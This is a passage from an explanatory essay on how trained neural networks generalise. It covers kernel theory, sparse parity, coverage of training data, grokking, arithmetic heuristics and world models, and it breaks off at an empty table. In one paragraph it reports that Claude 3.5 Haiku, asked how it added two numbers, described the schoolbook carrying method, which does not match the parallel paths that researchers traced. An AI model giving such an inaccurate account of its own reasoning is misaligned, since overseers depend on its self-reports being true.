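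The theorem is still a weak basis for saying that networks only match patterns, for much the same reason as Højer's description of a language model as a Markov kernel. It applies to any differentiable model trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned to do long addition perfectly. It shows that each training example influenced the output through gradients, which almost restates how training works.

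### Fixed and learned similarity

The answer depends largely on whether the similarity measure, called the kernel, is fixed before training or changes during it. Theorists have shown that in the limit of infinite width, under certain starting conditions, a network's weights barely move during training and its kernel stays fixed, which makes the network equivalent to a kernel machine. Guo and colleagues point out that this equivalence fails for networks of finite width, whose kernels change in response to the data. They also note that the best networks consistently outperform kernel machines built from untrained networks.

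Bell and colleagues trained a small network to separate three clusters of points and found that the values of its learned kernel did not follow the distance between points. Some examples near class boundaries counted for more than others in their class. The network also remained confident in regions far from any training data, where a bell-curve kernel would have fallen to almost zero. They conclude that most of what a network does is transform the input, and that the calculation after this is trivial.

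Domingos could reply that gradient descent only selects features from a space the architecture fixed in advance. This is true, but that space includes the gradients at every setting of the weights the network might reach. In a large network, those settings give a very wide range of features, and choosing among them is a large part of what people mean by learning a representation.

Psychologists argued about the same issue in infants. In 1999 Gary Marcus, the language model critic mentioned earlier, and colleagues played seven-month-old babies syllable sequences with a fixed pattern, such as "de-de-li" and "wi-wi-di". They then tested the babies on sequences made of new syllables, and the babies listened longer to those that broke the pattern. Marcus and colleagues took this as evidence that babies learn abstract rules, because the new syllables shared no relevant sounds with the old ones.

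That conclusion assumes that a statistical learner can only generalise if the raw inputs overlap. A network learns by adjusting the connections between particular units, so a new input has to activate some of the units that earlier inputs activated, but those can be hidden units. If babies encode whether each syllable repeats the one before it, then "de-de-li" and "ba-ba-po" both become "same, different", and a network that learns from this code can treat them alike. The experiment doesn't show whether babies use rules or such a code. Either way, the code has to come from evolution or learning, and one way to learn it is through error correction in hidden layers.

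### Sparse parity

A small example illustrates the difference between fixed and learned similarity. Each input has twenty bits, and its label is the exclusive-or of bits 1 and 2, a function that a single-layer network cannot compute. The other eighteen bits are irrelevant. Flipping bit 1 changes the label even though the new input differs in only one place, while flipping all eighteen irrelevant bits leaves the label the same.

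Suppose a nearest-neighbour learner stores 1,000 random examples and measures distance by the number of bits that differ. The nearest example to a new input is most often three flips away. Of the 1,140 ways to flip three bits, 834 leave the label unchanged, so an example at that distance gives the right answer about 73% of the time. At a distance of ten flips, the figure drops to 47%. Overall similarity therefore helps here, but the learner needs many examples because most of the bits it compares are irrelevant. A learner that compared only bits 1 and 2 would need four examples, one for each combination.

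A sparse parity generalises this task. Its label depends on whether an odd number of k particular bits, out of n, are on. A fixed kernel is provably limited in how well it can learn such labels. With n = 20 and k = 2, there are 190 pairs of relevant bits, each defining a different rule. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. If all inputs are equally likely and the labels are written as +1 and −1, the rules are therefore perpendicular when treated as vectors.

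A kernel machine with m stored examples can only output weighted sums of m functions, one for each example, and the kernel determines these functions before the machine sees any labels. The sums form a space of at most m dimensions, which cannot lie close to many more than m perpendicular vectors. It follows that the machine's squared error, averaged over the possible rules, is at least

1 − m / C(n, k)

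where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. A machine that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With 95 examples and two relevant bits out of twenty, the average error is at least one half, however cleverly the machine sets its weights and however long it computes. That is a modest requirement, but with ten relevant bits out of twenty, C(n, k) is 184,756. With two relevant bits out of a thousand, it is 499,500. The limit does not apply to an engineer who knows which bits matter, since a kernel that compares only those bits learns the task easily.

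A network can use its errors to find the relevant bits. Suppose it has one hidden layer and an initial output of zero, and one hidden unit starts with equal weights on all twenty bits. We now write the bits as +1 or −1 too. The unit outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Because the network's output starts at zero, the error on each input equals the label. Backpropagation changes each weight into the unit in proportion to this error times the bit, counting only the inputs on which the unit is active. Averaged over all inputs, this product has a size of 0.088 for bits 1 and 2 and 0.0046 for every other bit, so the first correction moves the relevant weights nineteen times as far as the irrelevant ones. The unit's outputs for two inputs with the same values for bits 1 and 2 begin to become more similar, whatever the other bits are.

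Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that training can succeed on this exclusive-or task, which a single step doesn't show. Her proof covers inputs of n equally likely bits and a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary gradient descent on small batches. The number of examples the network needs grows only slightly faster than n, whereas the minimum for fixed kernels grows with n². Parities of more bits remain hard for networks too. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that, with equally likely inputs, the number of training steps needed to learn a parity of k bits rises roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The first corrections become smaller as k grows, because they depend on how well the hidden unit's activity correlates with a product of k − 1 bits.

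Courtois and colleagues trained a network on a harder task, filling in shapes from their outlines, in which the relevant bits are not sparse. A simple procedure solves this by scanning each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" whenever it crosses the outline, which means keeping a running parity. Their network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training but failed on more complicated ones, so it had not learned the procedure.

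They then reduced the task to single rows of 128 bits and designed a network whose structure matched the procedure. They trained it on 10,000 rows with exactly ten bits on. The narrowest versions never found the solution unless their weights started very close to it. Versions at least eight units wide did find it, and one of them had an error of only 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty bits on, which are out-of-distribution. Apart from technical conditions, the kernel theorem applies both to the networks that learned the procedure and to those that did not. The success was fragile, since enlarging the window of bits that one layer took as input stopped the network from learning the procedure at any width.

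## Pattern matching as substitution of equivalent parts

A network that has learned a similarity measure can treat two inputs as the same even if they share no surface features. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of one form of this, the substitution of equivalent parts, and uses "pattern matching" to mean only that form.

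### Functional equivalence and coverage

Suppose a learner answers questions made of three tokens: a person, a relation and an attribute. Each answer takes two steps. The first two tokens pick out somebody, and the third asks for a fact about her. Ana's mother, Ben's aunt and Dan's teacher are all the same woman, Carla, but her name never appears in the data. The learner sees only six examples:

| Person | Relation | Attribute | Answer |
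|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | mother | birthplace | Lima |
| Ben | aunt | birthplace | Lima |
| Ana | mother | job | nurse |
| Ben | aunt | job | nurse |
| Ana | mother | hobby | chess |
| Dan | teacher | age | 52 |

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and lead to the same output in every one. "Ana, mother" and "Ben, aunt" share two contexts, birthplace and job, and have the same answer in both, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. The learner has never seen "Ben, aunt, hobby", but replacing "Ben, aunt" with "Ana, mother" gives "Ana, mother, hobby", whose answer is chess.

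The right answer to "Dan, teacher, hobby" is also chess. But "Dan, teacher" has only occurred with "age", and no other fragment has occurred with "age", so no swap leads from this question to a training example.

Coverage is the set of inputs that one or more swaps can reach from the training data. It includes "Ben, aunt, hobby" but not "Dan, teacher, hobby". The number k sets how much evidence a swap requires. If the data also included the fact that Eva's boss, a different woman, was born in Lima, a learner with k = 1 would treat Eva's boss as interchangeable with Ana's mother and wrongly conclude that the boss plays chess. With k = 2, it would avoid this mistake but reach fewer inputs.

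Once k is chosen, coverage depends only on the data. Chang and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes it for inputs of fixed length, so before training a network, a researcher can predict which test inputs it will get right. By definition, a learner that relies only on such swaps can't be trusted outside coverage. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave like this learner and how much evidence they need.

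### Experiments on random two-step tasks

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from random starting weights on tasks with the same structure as the Carla example. The tasks used 50 tokens and two randomly filled tables. The first table gave a hidden token for each pair of input tokens, and the second gave the output for each combination of hidden token and third token. Random tables have no other regularities, such as symmetry, that a network could use instead of swaps. They kept 30% of each table's entries out of training and drew training sets of various sizes from the roughly 61,000 inputs that used only the remaining entries.

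With 5,000 training examples, every test input whose two steps both occurred in training was inside coverage at k = 1, but this was not enough for the networks to learn them all. Even with 10,000 examples and up to 50,000 passes through them, accuracy depended strongly on k. The network learned test inputs with several supporting contexts early, and those with few late or not at all. Under ordinary training, accuracy on these inputs jumped from failure to near perfection at about 20,000 examples.

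In this task, one shared context is weak evidence that two fragments are equivalent. Two randomly chosen fragments lead to the same hidden token about one time in 50. If they lead to different hidden tokens, their outputs still agree in any given context one time in 50. The probability that the fragments are equivalent is therefore about 50% after one agreement and about 98% after two.

Fragments that led to the same hidden token came to produce similar activity in the network's lower layers, and the similarity was greater when k was higher. When the experimenters replaced this activity with activity from a fragment that led to a different hidden token, the output changed to match. The network had in effect formed a representation of Carla, although it was never shown her name.

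### How the required data grow

Chang and colleagues also proved how many training examples a learner of this kind needs before coverage includes every new combination of steps seen in training. With n tokens and a requirement of k shared contexts, the number grows as

N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

apart from logarithmic factors. A rough argument gives the same exponent. There are n³ possible inputs, so each one is in the training set with probability p = N/n³. Two fragments both occur with a particular third token with probability p², and there are n third tokens, so they share np² contexts on average. When this number is small, the chance of at least k shared contexts is roughly (np²)^k. Each fragment has about n others that lead to the same hidden token. For swaps to connect them all, each needs at least one or so linked partner, which requires n(np²)^k to be about 1. Solving for p and multiplying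 by n³ gives the formula.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. At k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by about 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by 8.

The measured exponent was 2.26, which corresponds to a k of about 2. It was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so the amount of data needed did not grow more slowly for larger models. The exponent for a small Mamba model, which has a different architecture, also fell within the predicted range of 2 to 2.5. This is reasonable support for the theory, but the range is fairly wide and the experiments only went from 50 to 200 tokens. Chang and colleagues describe the exponents as invariant across model sizes in all their tasks, but in a task with two parallel first steps, the exponent fell from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17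 in the largest.

Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the networks trained. No learner could have beaten chance, because each of these test inputs used at least one table entry that never occurred in training, and since the tables were random, that entry could have been anything. The failures inside coverage are more informative, because the training data did contain evidence for the right answer, but the networks needed more of it.

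### Path ambiguity

Swapping becomes much harder when one token affects the output in two ways. Suppose the questions also ask what a child calls the woman. The answer depends on both who she is and the relation, since Ana says "Mum" and Ben says "Auntie". "Ana, mother" and "Ben, aunt" still pick out Carla, but they are no longer interchangeable. A learner can swap "Ana, mother" only with another "mother" fragment that picks out Carla, such as "Fay, mother" if Fay is Ana's sister, so the evidence about Carla is split by relation.

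Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. They tested it with a task in which the second token fed into both steps. GPT-2 failed to reach full accuracy on new combinations even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available inputs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96%. Its internal activity was still grouped by each combination of hidden token and second token, so it had learned many separate versions of each hidden token instead of one.

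Writing out intermediate steps reduces the amount of data a network needs. When the experimenters trained networks to output the hidden tokens before the answer, the exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the exponents for two, three and five steps were then nearly the same. A network that receives an error signal on each hidden token doesn't have to infer that token from shared contexts, so it can learn a long chain as a series of single steps.

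Path ambiguity remained a problem even with written steps. The networks did better on the two-route task but still fell short of perfect accuracy under training conditions that were sufficient for the plain two-step task. Chang and colleagues say this is probably because training still provides little evidence that fragments with the same hidden token are interchangeable in the second step. They suggest that this may be why language models struggle with planning, where one action can affect the outcome in several ways, but they did not test this on planning problems.

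### New sequences of known operations

A different group studied a related question with a test in which a learner could have answered even the hardest inputs, unlike in the previous study. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a list of operations and a string of letters, and trained them to output the result of applying the operations in order. In one version, each of the six operations was a random one-to-one code that replaced every letter with another. The test used sequences of operations missing from training.

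Here the training data usually do determine the answer. For example, with operations A, B, C and D, suppose "A then B" is missing but training includes "A then D", "C then D" and "C then B". Applying the first sequence forwards, the second backwards and the third forwards gives "A then B", because D and C cancel out. Networks trained only on final outputs nevertheless got exactly 0% on missing sequences of every length from two to six. They had reached 100% on their training data, so there were no wrong answers left to correct, but they still had not learned operations they could recombine.

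Networks also trained on the intermediate strings were almost perfect on the same test. Their accuracy fell when operations appeared in positions that had been rare in training, so they too depended on what the data covered.

Another version used ordinary operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences of these operations often produce the same result, and networks trained only on final outputs could use this. Their accuracy on sequences left out of training rose from near zero, when none of those sequences had the same overall effect as a training sequence, to roughly 80% when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues point out that their equivalence holds between whole sequences of operations, while Chang's holds between fragments of input, but in both cases the network succeeds on a new input because it behaves like something seen in training.

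Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function, and only minimally otherwise. The programs differed in many uncontrolled ways, so they do not claim that equivalence is the only explanation.

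### Properties of functions and the reversal curse

Chang and colleagues name two mechanisms that could take a learner beyond coverage, though they don't claim the list is complete. One is using a general property of a function. A learner that knows the order of numbers in a sum doesn't matter can get 58 + 31 from 31 + 58, even if its data has no shared contexts showing that these particular numbers can be swapped. Knowing that one part of the input never affects the output would help in the same way.

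A sceptic could reply that such a property is a more abstract pattern, since a network has to learn it from finitely many examples. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but the two mechanisms lead to different predictions. Swapping requires evidence about the particular fragments involved, whereas a property learned from some inputs applies to all inputs.

Chang and colleagues use this distinction to interpret the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Sentences in one direction contain no evidence about which fragments are interchangeable in the other, so a learner that only swaps fragments can't infer "B is A" from "A is B". It would need to learn the general property that the relation can be inverted.

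The error signal gives a more direct explanation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a language model trained on "A is B" learns to predict B from a context containing A. That sentence doesn't train it to predict A from a context containing B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. After training on forward facts alone, the block of weights that would have to store the reversed facts is exactly zero, and the model gives the right answer no higher probability than the wrong ones.

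Developers can remove the symptom by changing what the model has to predict, such as by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training it to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such methods on four tests of reversal. The methods worked only when the model had to predict A itself during training. Evidence from inside the networks also suggested that they stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries rather than one fact that can be read in both directions. The extra corrections taught the networks the reverse direction, but apparently not that the two statements are equivalent.

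### Reusing one operation

The other mechanism reuses the same operation at several points in a computation. Chang's random tasks ruled this out by using a different table for each step, but ordinary questions often allow it. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Both steps recall a stored fact. Researchers call these two-hop questions.

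A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, which makes reuse difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on a large set of invented facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance throughout, even though the network had learned both facts.

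The failure comes from where the network stores facts. For a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the first answer, John Lennon in the example, and the upper layers have to look up his spouse. If training has stored that fact only in the lower layers, the upper layers have no access to it. Training on single facts didn't correct this, because the network already got them right.

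Running the same layers more than once can give a network the missing ability. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained networks on 40,000 facts, 5% of which never occurred in a two-hop question. An ordinary eight-layer network never learned to combine those facts. A four-layer network that ran its layers twice, for the same total depth, did learn to. Looping also substantially improved performance in Zhang's experiments.

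Kohli's network, looping through its layers four times, fitted its training questions after about a hundred passes through the data. It later learned to answer new questions about facts it had already combined, but could answer questions about facts it had never combined only after about ten thousand passes. Kohli and colleagues also found that running more loops at test time let networks answer questions with more hops than any in training, although too many loops made the answers worse.

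The looped and ordinary networks both learned by gradient descent from the same facts and questions, so error correction alone cannot explain why only the looped networks handled combinations they had not seen in training. Architecture also mattered in the simpler case of exclusive-or, which a single layer could not compute. An ordinary eight-layer network could in principle store every fact in both its lower and upper layers, but fitting the training examples does not require it to.

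### Larger models and natural language

These experiments tested particular networks on tasks designed to isolate one mechanism, so they don't show that large language models rely on that mechanism alone. Natural text is full of symmetries and repeated operations that the random tables left out, and Chang's algorithm does not yet handle inputs of varying length. As a result, nobody can compute the coverage of a large model's training text, and a correct answer to a new question might come from swapping familiar parts or from something more general.

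Controlled experiments have begun to use natural language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's friend. With the best mixture of statements, a model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about these people. For people who had only plain biographies, accuracy never exceeded about 2%, even in models that correctly answered 97% of simple questions about them. The failure persisted in a baseline test of models with up to 774 million parameters, which is still small.

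*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt contained all the necessary facts: the birth years of three people, and three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of them. The largest transformers chose the right year about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is a first sign of the ability, at a scale well below commercial systems.

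In the tests by Karmim and Kohli, the model had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can write "John Lennon" first and then treat the second hop as a new, simple question, with all its layers available again. This form of reuse needs no change to the architecture, but none of these experiments tested whether reward training makes models better at it.

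## Rules of thumb and algorithms found inside trained networks

A correct answer to a new question is rarely enough to show how a network produced it. Researchers can also examine every weight and intermediate number in the network, and they use two main methods to do this.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to identify some property of the input from a network's internal activity. For example, they might record the activity while a model processes many sentences, then train a probe to identify the subject of each one. If the probe works on new sentences, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe can also compute the property itself from traces of the raw input, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

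In an intervention, experimenters change the network's activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can delete a component, copy in activity from another input (as Chang and colleagues did in their two-step tasks), or calculate an edit from a theory of how the network works. If deleting a component makes the answer wrong, the network was relying on that component. An edit that produces exactly the answer a different input should have is stronger evidence, because random damage would hardly ever do this. The result still covers only the inputs tested, and a different account of the mechanism may predict the same changes.

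### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this. Accuracy on new inputs often rose sharply long after accuracy on the training inputs had reached 100%, a delay now known as grokking.

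In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with p = 113. The network receives each number as an unrelated token, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs got close to 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

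The network turns each number into an angle. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. At one of the frequencies the network uses, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 is then 12 full turns plus 44/113 of a turn, which is an angle of about 140°. The number 50 is 6 full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°. The two angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, or about 210°, which is also the angle for 37.

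The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds angles by the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, the first line is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), which is about −0.864, the cosine of 210°. For each possible answer, the network then computes the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. A single frequency separates some answers poorly, since 45 lands only 3° away from 37. The network therefore adds up the cosines from five frequencies:

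| Frequency (113ths of a turn per unit) | Answer 37 | Answer 45 | Answer 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Sum | 5.00 | 1.40 | −1.97 |

The table weights the frequencies equally, which is a simplification, but interventions confirm the general scheme. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions of internal activity that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

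This algorithm is not pattern matching in any of the four senses distinguished earlier. A lookup table has no entry for a new pair. Averaging over similar training pairs would not help, because the pairs most like "100, 50" share one of its numbers and all have a different answer from it. Swapping equivalent parts fails too, because replacing one number with another always changes the remainder, so coverage, as Chang and colleagues define it, contains only the training pairs. The angles are not a shortcut, since they determine the answer. The algorithm is still narrow, because it works for 113 tokens and one modulus, and the network could not use it on a token it had never seen.

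### Why training moved on from memorising

Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circle algorithm gradually took over on the training pairs, with no visible change in test accuracy. Test accuracy jumped only after this gradual change, as the network shed its remaining memorised answers.

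Training continued to change the network even though it made no mistakes, because the loss is −log p, which reaches zero only if p, the probability of the right answer, is exactly 1. The loss is about 0.005 if the score for the right answer is 10 higher than each of the 112 others, and about 0.00003 if it is 15 higher. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the gap.

The other ingredient is weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

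total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger scores reduce the prediction loss but usually require larger weights, which the penalty shrinks. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the balance between the two favours whichever mechanism produces a given lead with smaller weights. Memorising needs extra weight for nearly every additional training pair, while a general algorithm handles additional pairs with the same weights. Above some critical number of examples, the algorithm therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. Memorising still comes first because the network learns it faster.

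The theory predicts that if a network that has already grokked continues training on a small enough part of the same data, memorising becomes the more efficient mechanism again and the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in experiments and called it ungrokking. The result is good evidence for their account because they predicted it before testing it, and because other explanations of forgetting usually involve new examples that overwrite old knowledge, whereas here there were no new examples. They also found that training on roughly the critical number of examples can produce a network that generalises only partly, in one case with a test accuracy of 83%.

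In both directions, the network was already answering its training examples correctly, so wrong answers did not cause it to change method. Both mechanisms achieve a low prediction loss, and training favours the one that does so with smaller weights. In Nanda's experiments, networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) never grokked modular addition. Other researchers have argued that quirks of the training procedure can sometimes supply this pressure without an explicit penalty. With enough training data, the delay disappears, and training and test loss fall together.

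*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from. In its two-layer networks, several frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and which one comes to dominate depends on the unit's random starting weights. Each unit gives a noisy signal about the answer, but the noise cancels when the network combines the signals from many units. The paper divides the generalising phase into two parts and attributes both to the opposing effects of the prediction loss and weight decay, with weight decay removing what remains of the memorised solution.

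### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things, and the mechanisms found in them are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues intervened on several language models to find the parts that matter for simple sums, then examined individual hidden units. Many units acted as rules of thumb. A unit might respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, or when the result has a certain form, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. One unit responded to results between 4 and 6, and the answers whose scores it raised most included "5", "05" and "005".

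No single unit of this kind can do a sum. But if one makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for multiples of some number, their combined effect can make the right answer the most likely. Switching off the units whose rules applied to a sum reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number at random. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also found that this mechanism was the main source of accuracy from early in training, so they saw no change of method like the one in grokking.

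In March 2025 Anthropic published a related finding about its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, traced which features influenced which others, and checked the results by intervening on the model itself. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combined the approximate sizes of the two numbers to get a sum near 92. The other determined the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers cautioned that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

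In both findings, the individual components do pattern matching. The last-digit path looks up an answer in something like a table of digit pairs, much as people remember that six and nine make fifteen. It also treats 36 and 76 as interchangeable, which is a form of substitution. The path for size responds in similar ways to numbers near 36, which is closer to similarity-weighted recall. A single heuristic is like a shortcut, because "ends in 5" does not determine the answer. But together the components can answer many sums that no component stores, so none of these labels fits the whole mechanism. Schoolbook addition also consists of table lookups, but it arranges them in an order that works for numbers of any length. A bag of heuristics has no such order, which is a reason to expect errors on sums its rules do not cover well.

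Some of the apparent mess may also come from the tools. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some of the same language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the circle algorithm. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a helix would produce roughly this mix of units that respond to ranges and to repeating patterns. Similarly, researchers knew that small networks could grok modular multiplication, but the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that appearance to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition.

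In arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. With p = 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network was again doing addition on a circle. Failing to find an algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than an intervention that confirms one.

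### Board positions and orbits

Some networks also represent the situation that produced their data. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in randomly generated legal games of Othello, in which players capture a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. The network received only the names of the squares played, never a board or the rules. Nearly all its predictions were legal. This remained true when the researchers removed all games that began with one particular move of the four possible from training and tested the network on those games, so it could not have been looking up stored games.

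Their probes could read the board from the network's activity with errors on about 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter in an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activity so that the probe would read a disc as having the other colour. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could reach. A probe alone could not have shown that the predictions depended on this activity. The next year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe worked if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white.

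In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager disputed what this implies. They found many hidden units that followed local rules, such as using the latest move and the contents of a few squares in the same line to infer that a disc had just changed colour. On their account, the network computes the board from a large bag of heuristics and has no compact procedure for updating it. The interventions still show that the network uses a representation of the board, because the local rules concern how it arrives at one. The distinction matters in rare positions, where a compact procedure would still work but a collection of local rules might not cover the case.

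Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this type of model differently in 2025. They gave pretrained networks a little training on a new task and examined which distinctions the networks carried over. When networks trained on Othello reconstructed the board, they often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. This is partly because two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, so the loss at that point in the game does not separate them, although later moves may. In Chang's terms, the two boards are interchangeable in that context.

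In the best-known experiment from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the network had relied on this law, it should have adapted easily, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. An automated search for a formula that described them returned a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

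The network could predict orbits without learning about forces. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, so a network can work out the ellipse from earlier positions and use it to predict the planet's path. Johannes Kepler did much the same in the early seventeenth century, decades before Newton explained why the orbits have that shape. The experiment shows that a network can reach very low prediction error without learning the more general law. Failing the test with forces does not establish that the network merely recalled similar orbits, because a network that fits ellipses would fail it too. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to identify what the network computes.

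### Symbol-like structure in language models

A network that represents a sentence as a list of numbers has to record how the words are arranged. If it simply added up one list for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that pairs each word with a role, such as subject or object:

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

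Here f_i is the list of numbers for a word and r_i is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b reshape the total into E, the representation of the whole sentence.

Engineers did not build this structure into current language models, but McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether it arises in training. They fitted the formula to a network's internal activity and then replaced the activity with the formula's output. In seven language models, they started with the activity at the full stop after a sentence or a list. A decoder they had trained to reconstruct the words from the real activity could also reconstruct them from the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues point out that this is evidence only of what the activity contains, because the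 decoder was a separate network and the language models might not use the same information.

They therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. For six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, they replaced the model's representations of the input at every layer. Its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal. They also edited individual parts of the representations. When the input was "The spy helped the clever poet", they moved "clever" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edits, the model gave the intended response about 90% of the time.

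McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a network stores "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated entries. They left some pairings of word and role out of the data used to fit the formula. If the entries were unrelated, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing pairings. Its predictions beat the best possible guessing strategy in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. So the model seems to combine words and roles systematically, at least in language, logic and code.

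The structure is only approximate. For grammatically varied sentences, the decoder reconstructed 71% correctly from the activity in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the formula's cleaner version of that activity. McCoy, a linguist at Yale, and colleagues conclude that networks come close to symbol systems without exactly implementing them. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance.

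The study also does not show how a model computes its answers, because it examines how the model represents the question. A model could represent "3" as the second number and still multiply it by rules of thumb. A structured representation does not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations, either. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may build the structure only for combinations that occur in the data, which would fit the dependence on coverage in Chang's experiments.

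### What determines the mechanism

Error-driven training can thus produce a memorised table, a collection of heuristics or a compact algorithm, and experiments on small networks have begun to show what tips the balance. One part of *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 7,560 networks on the same 368 sums with p = 23, varying only the learning rate and the weight decay. Four of the runs illustrate the range of outcomes:

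| Learning rate | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
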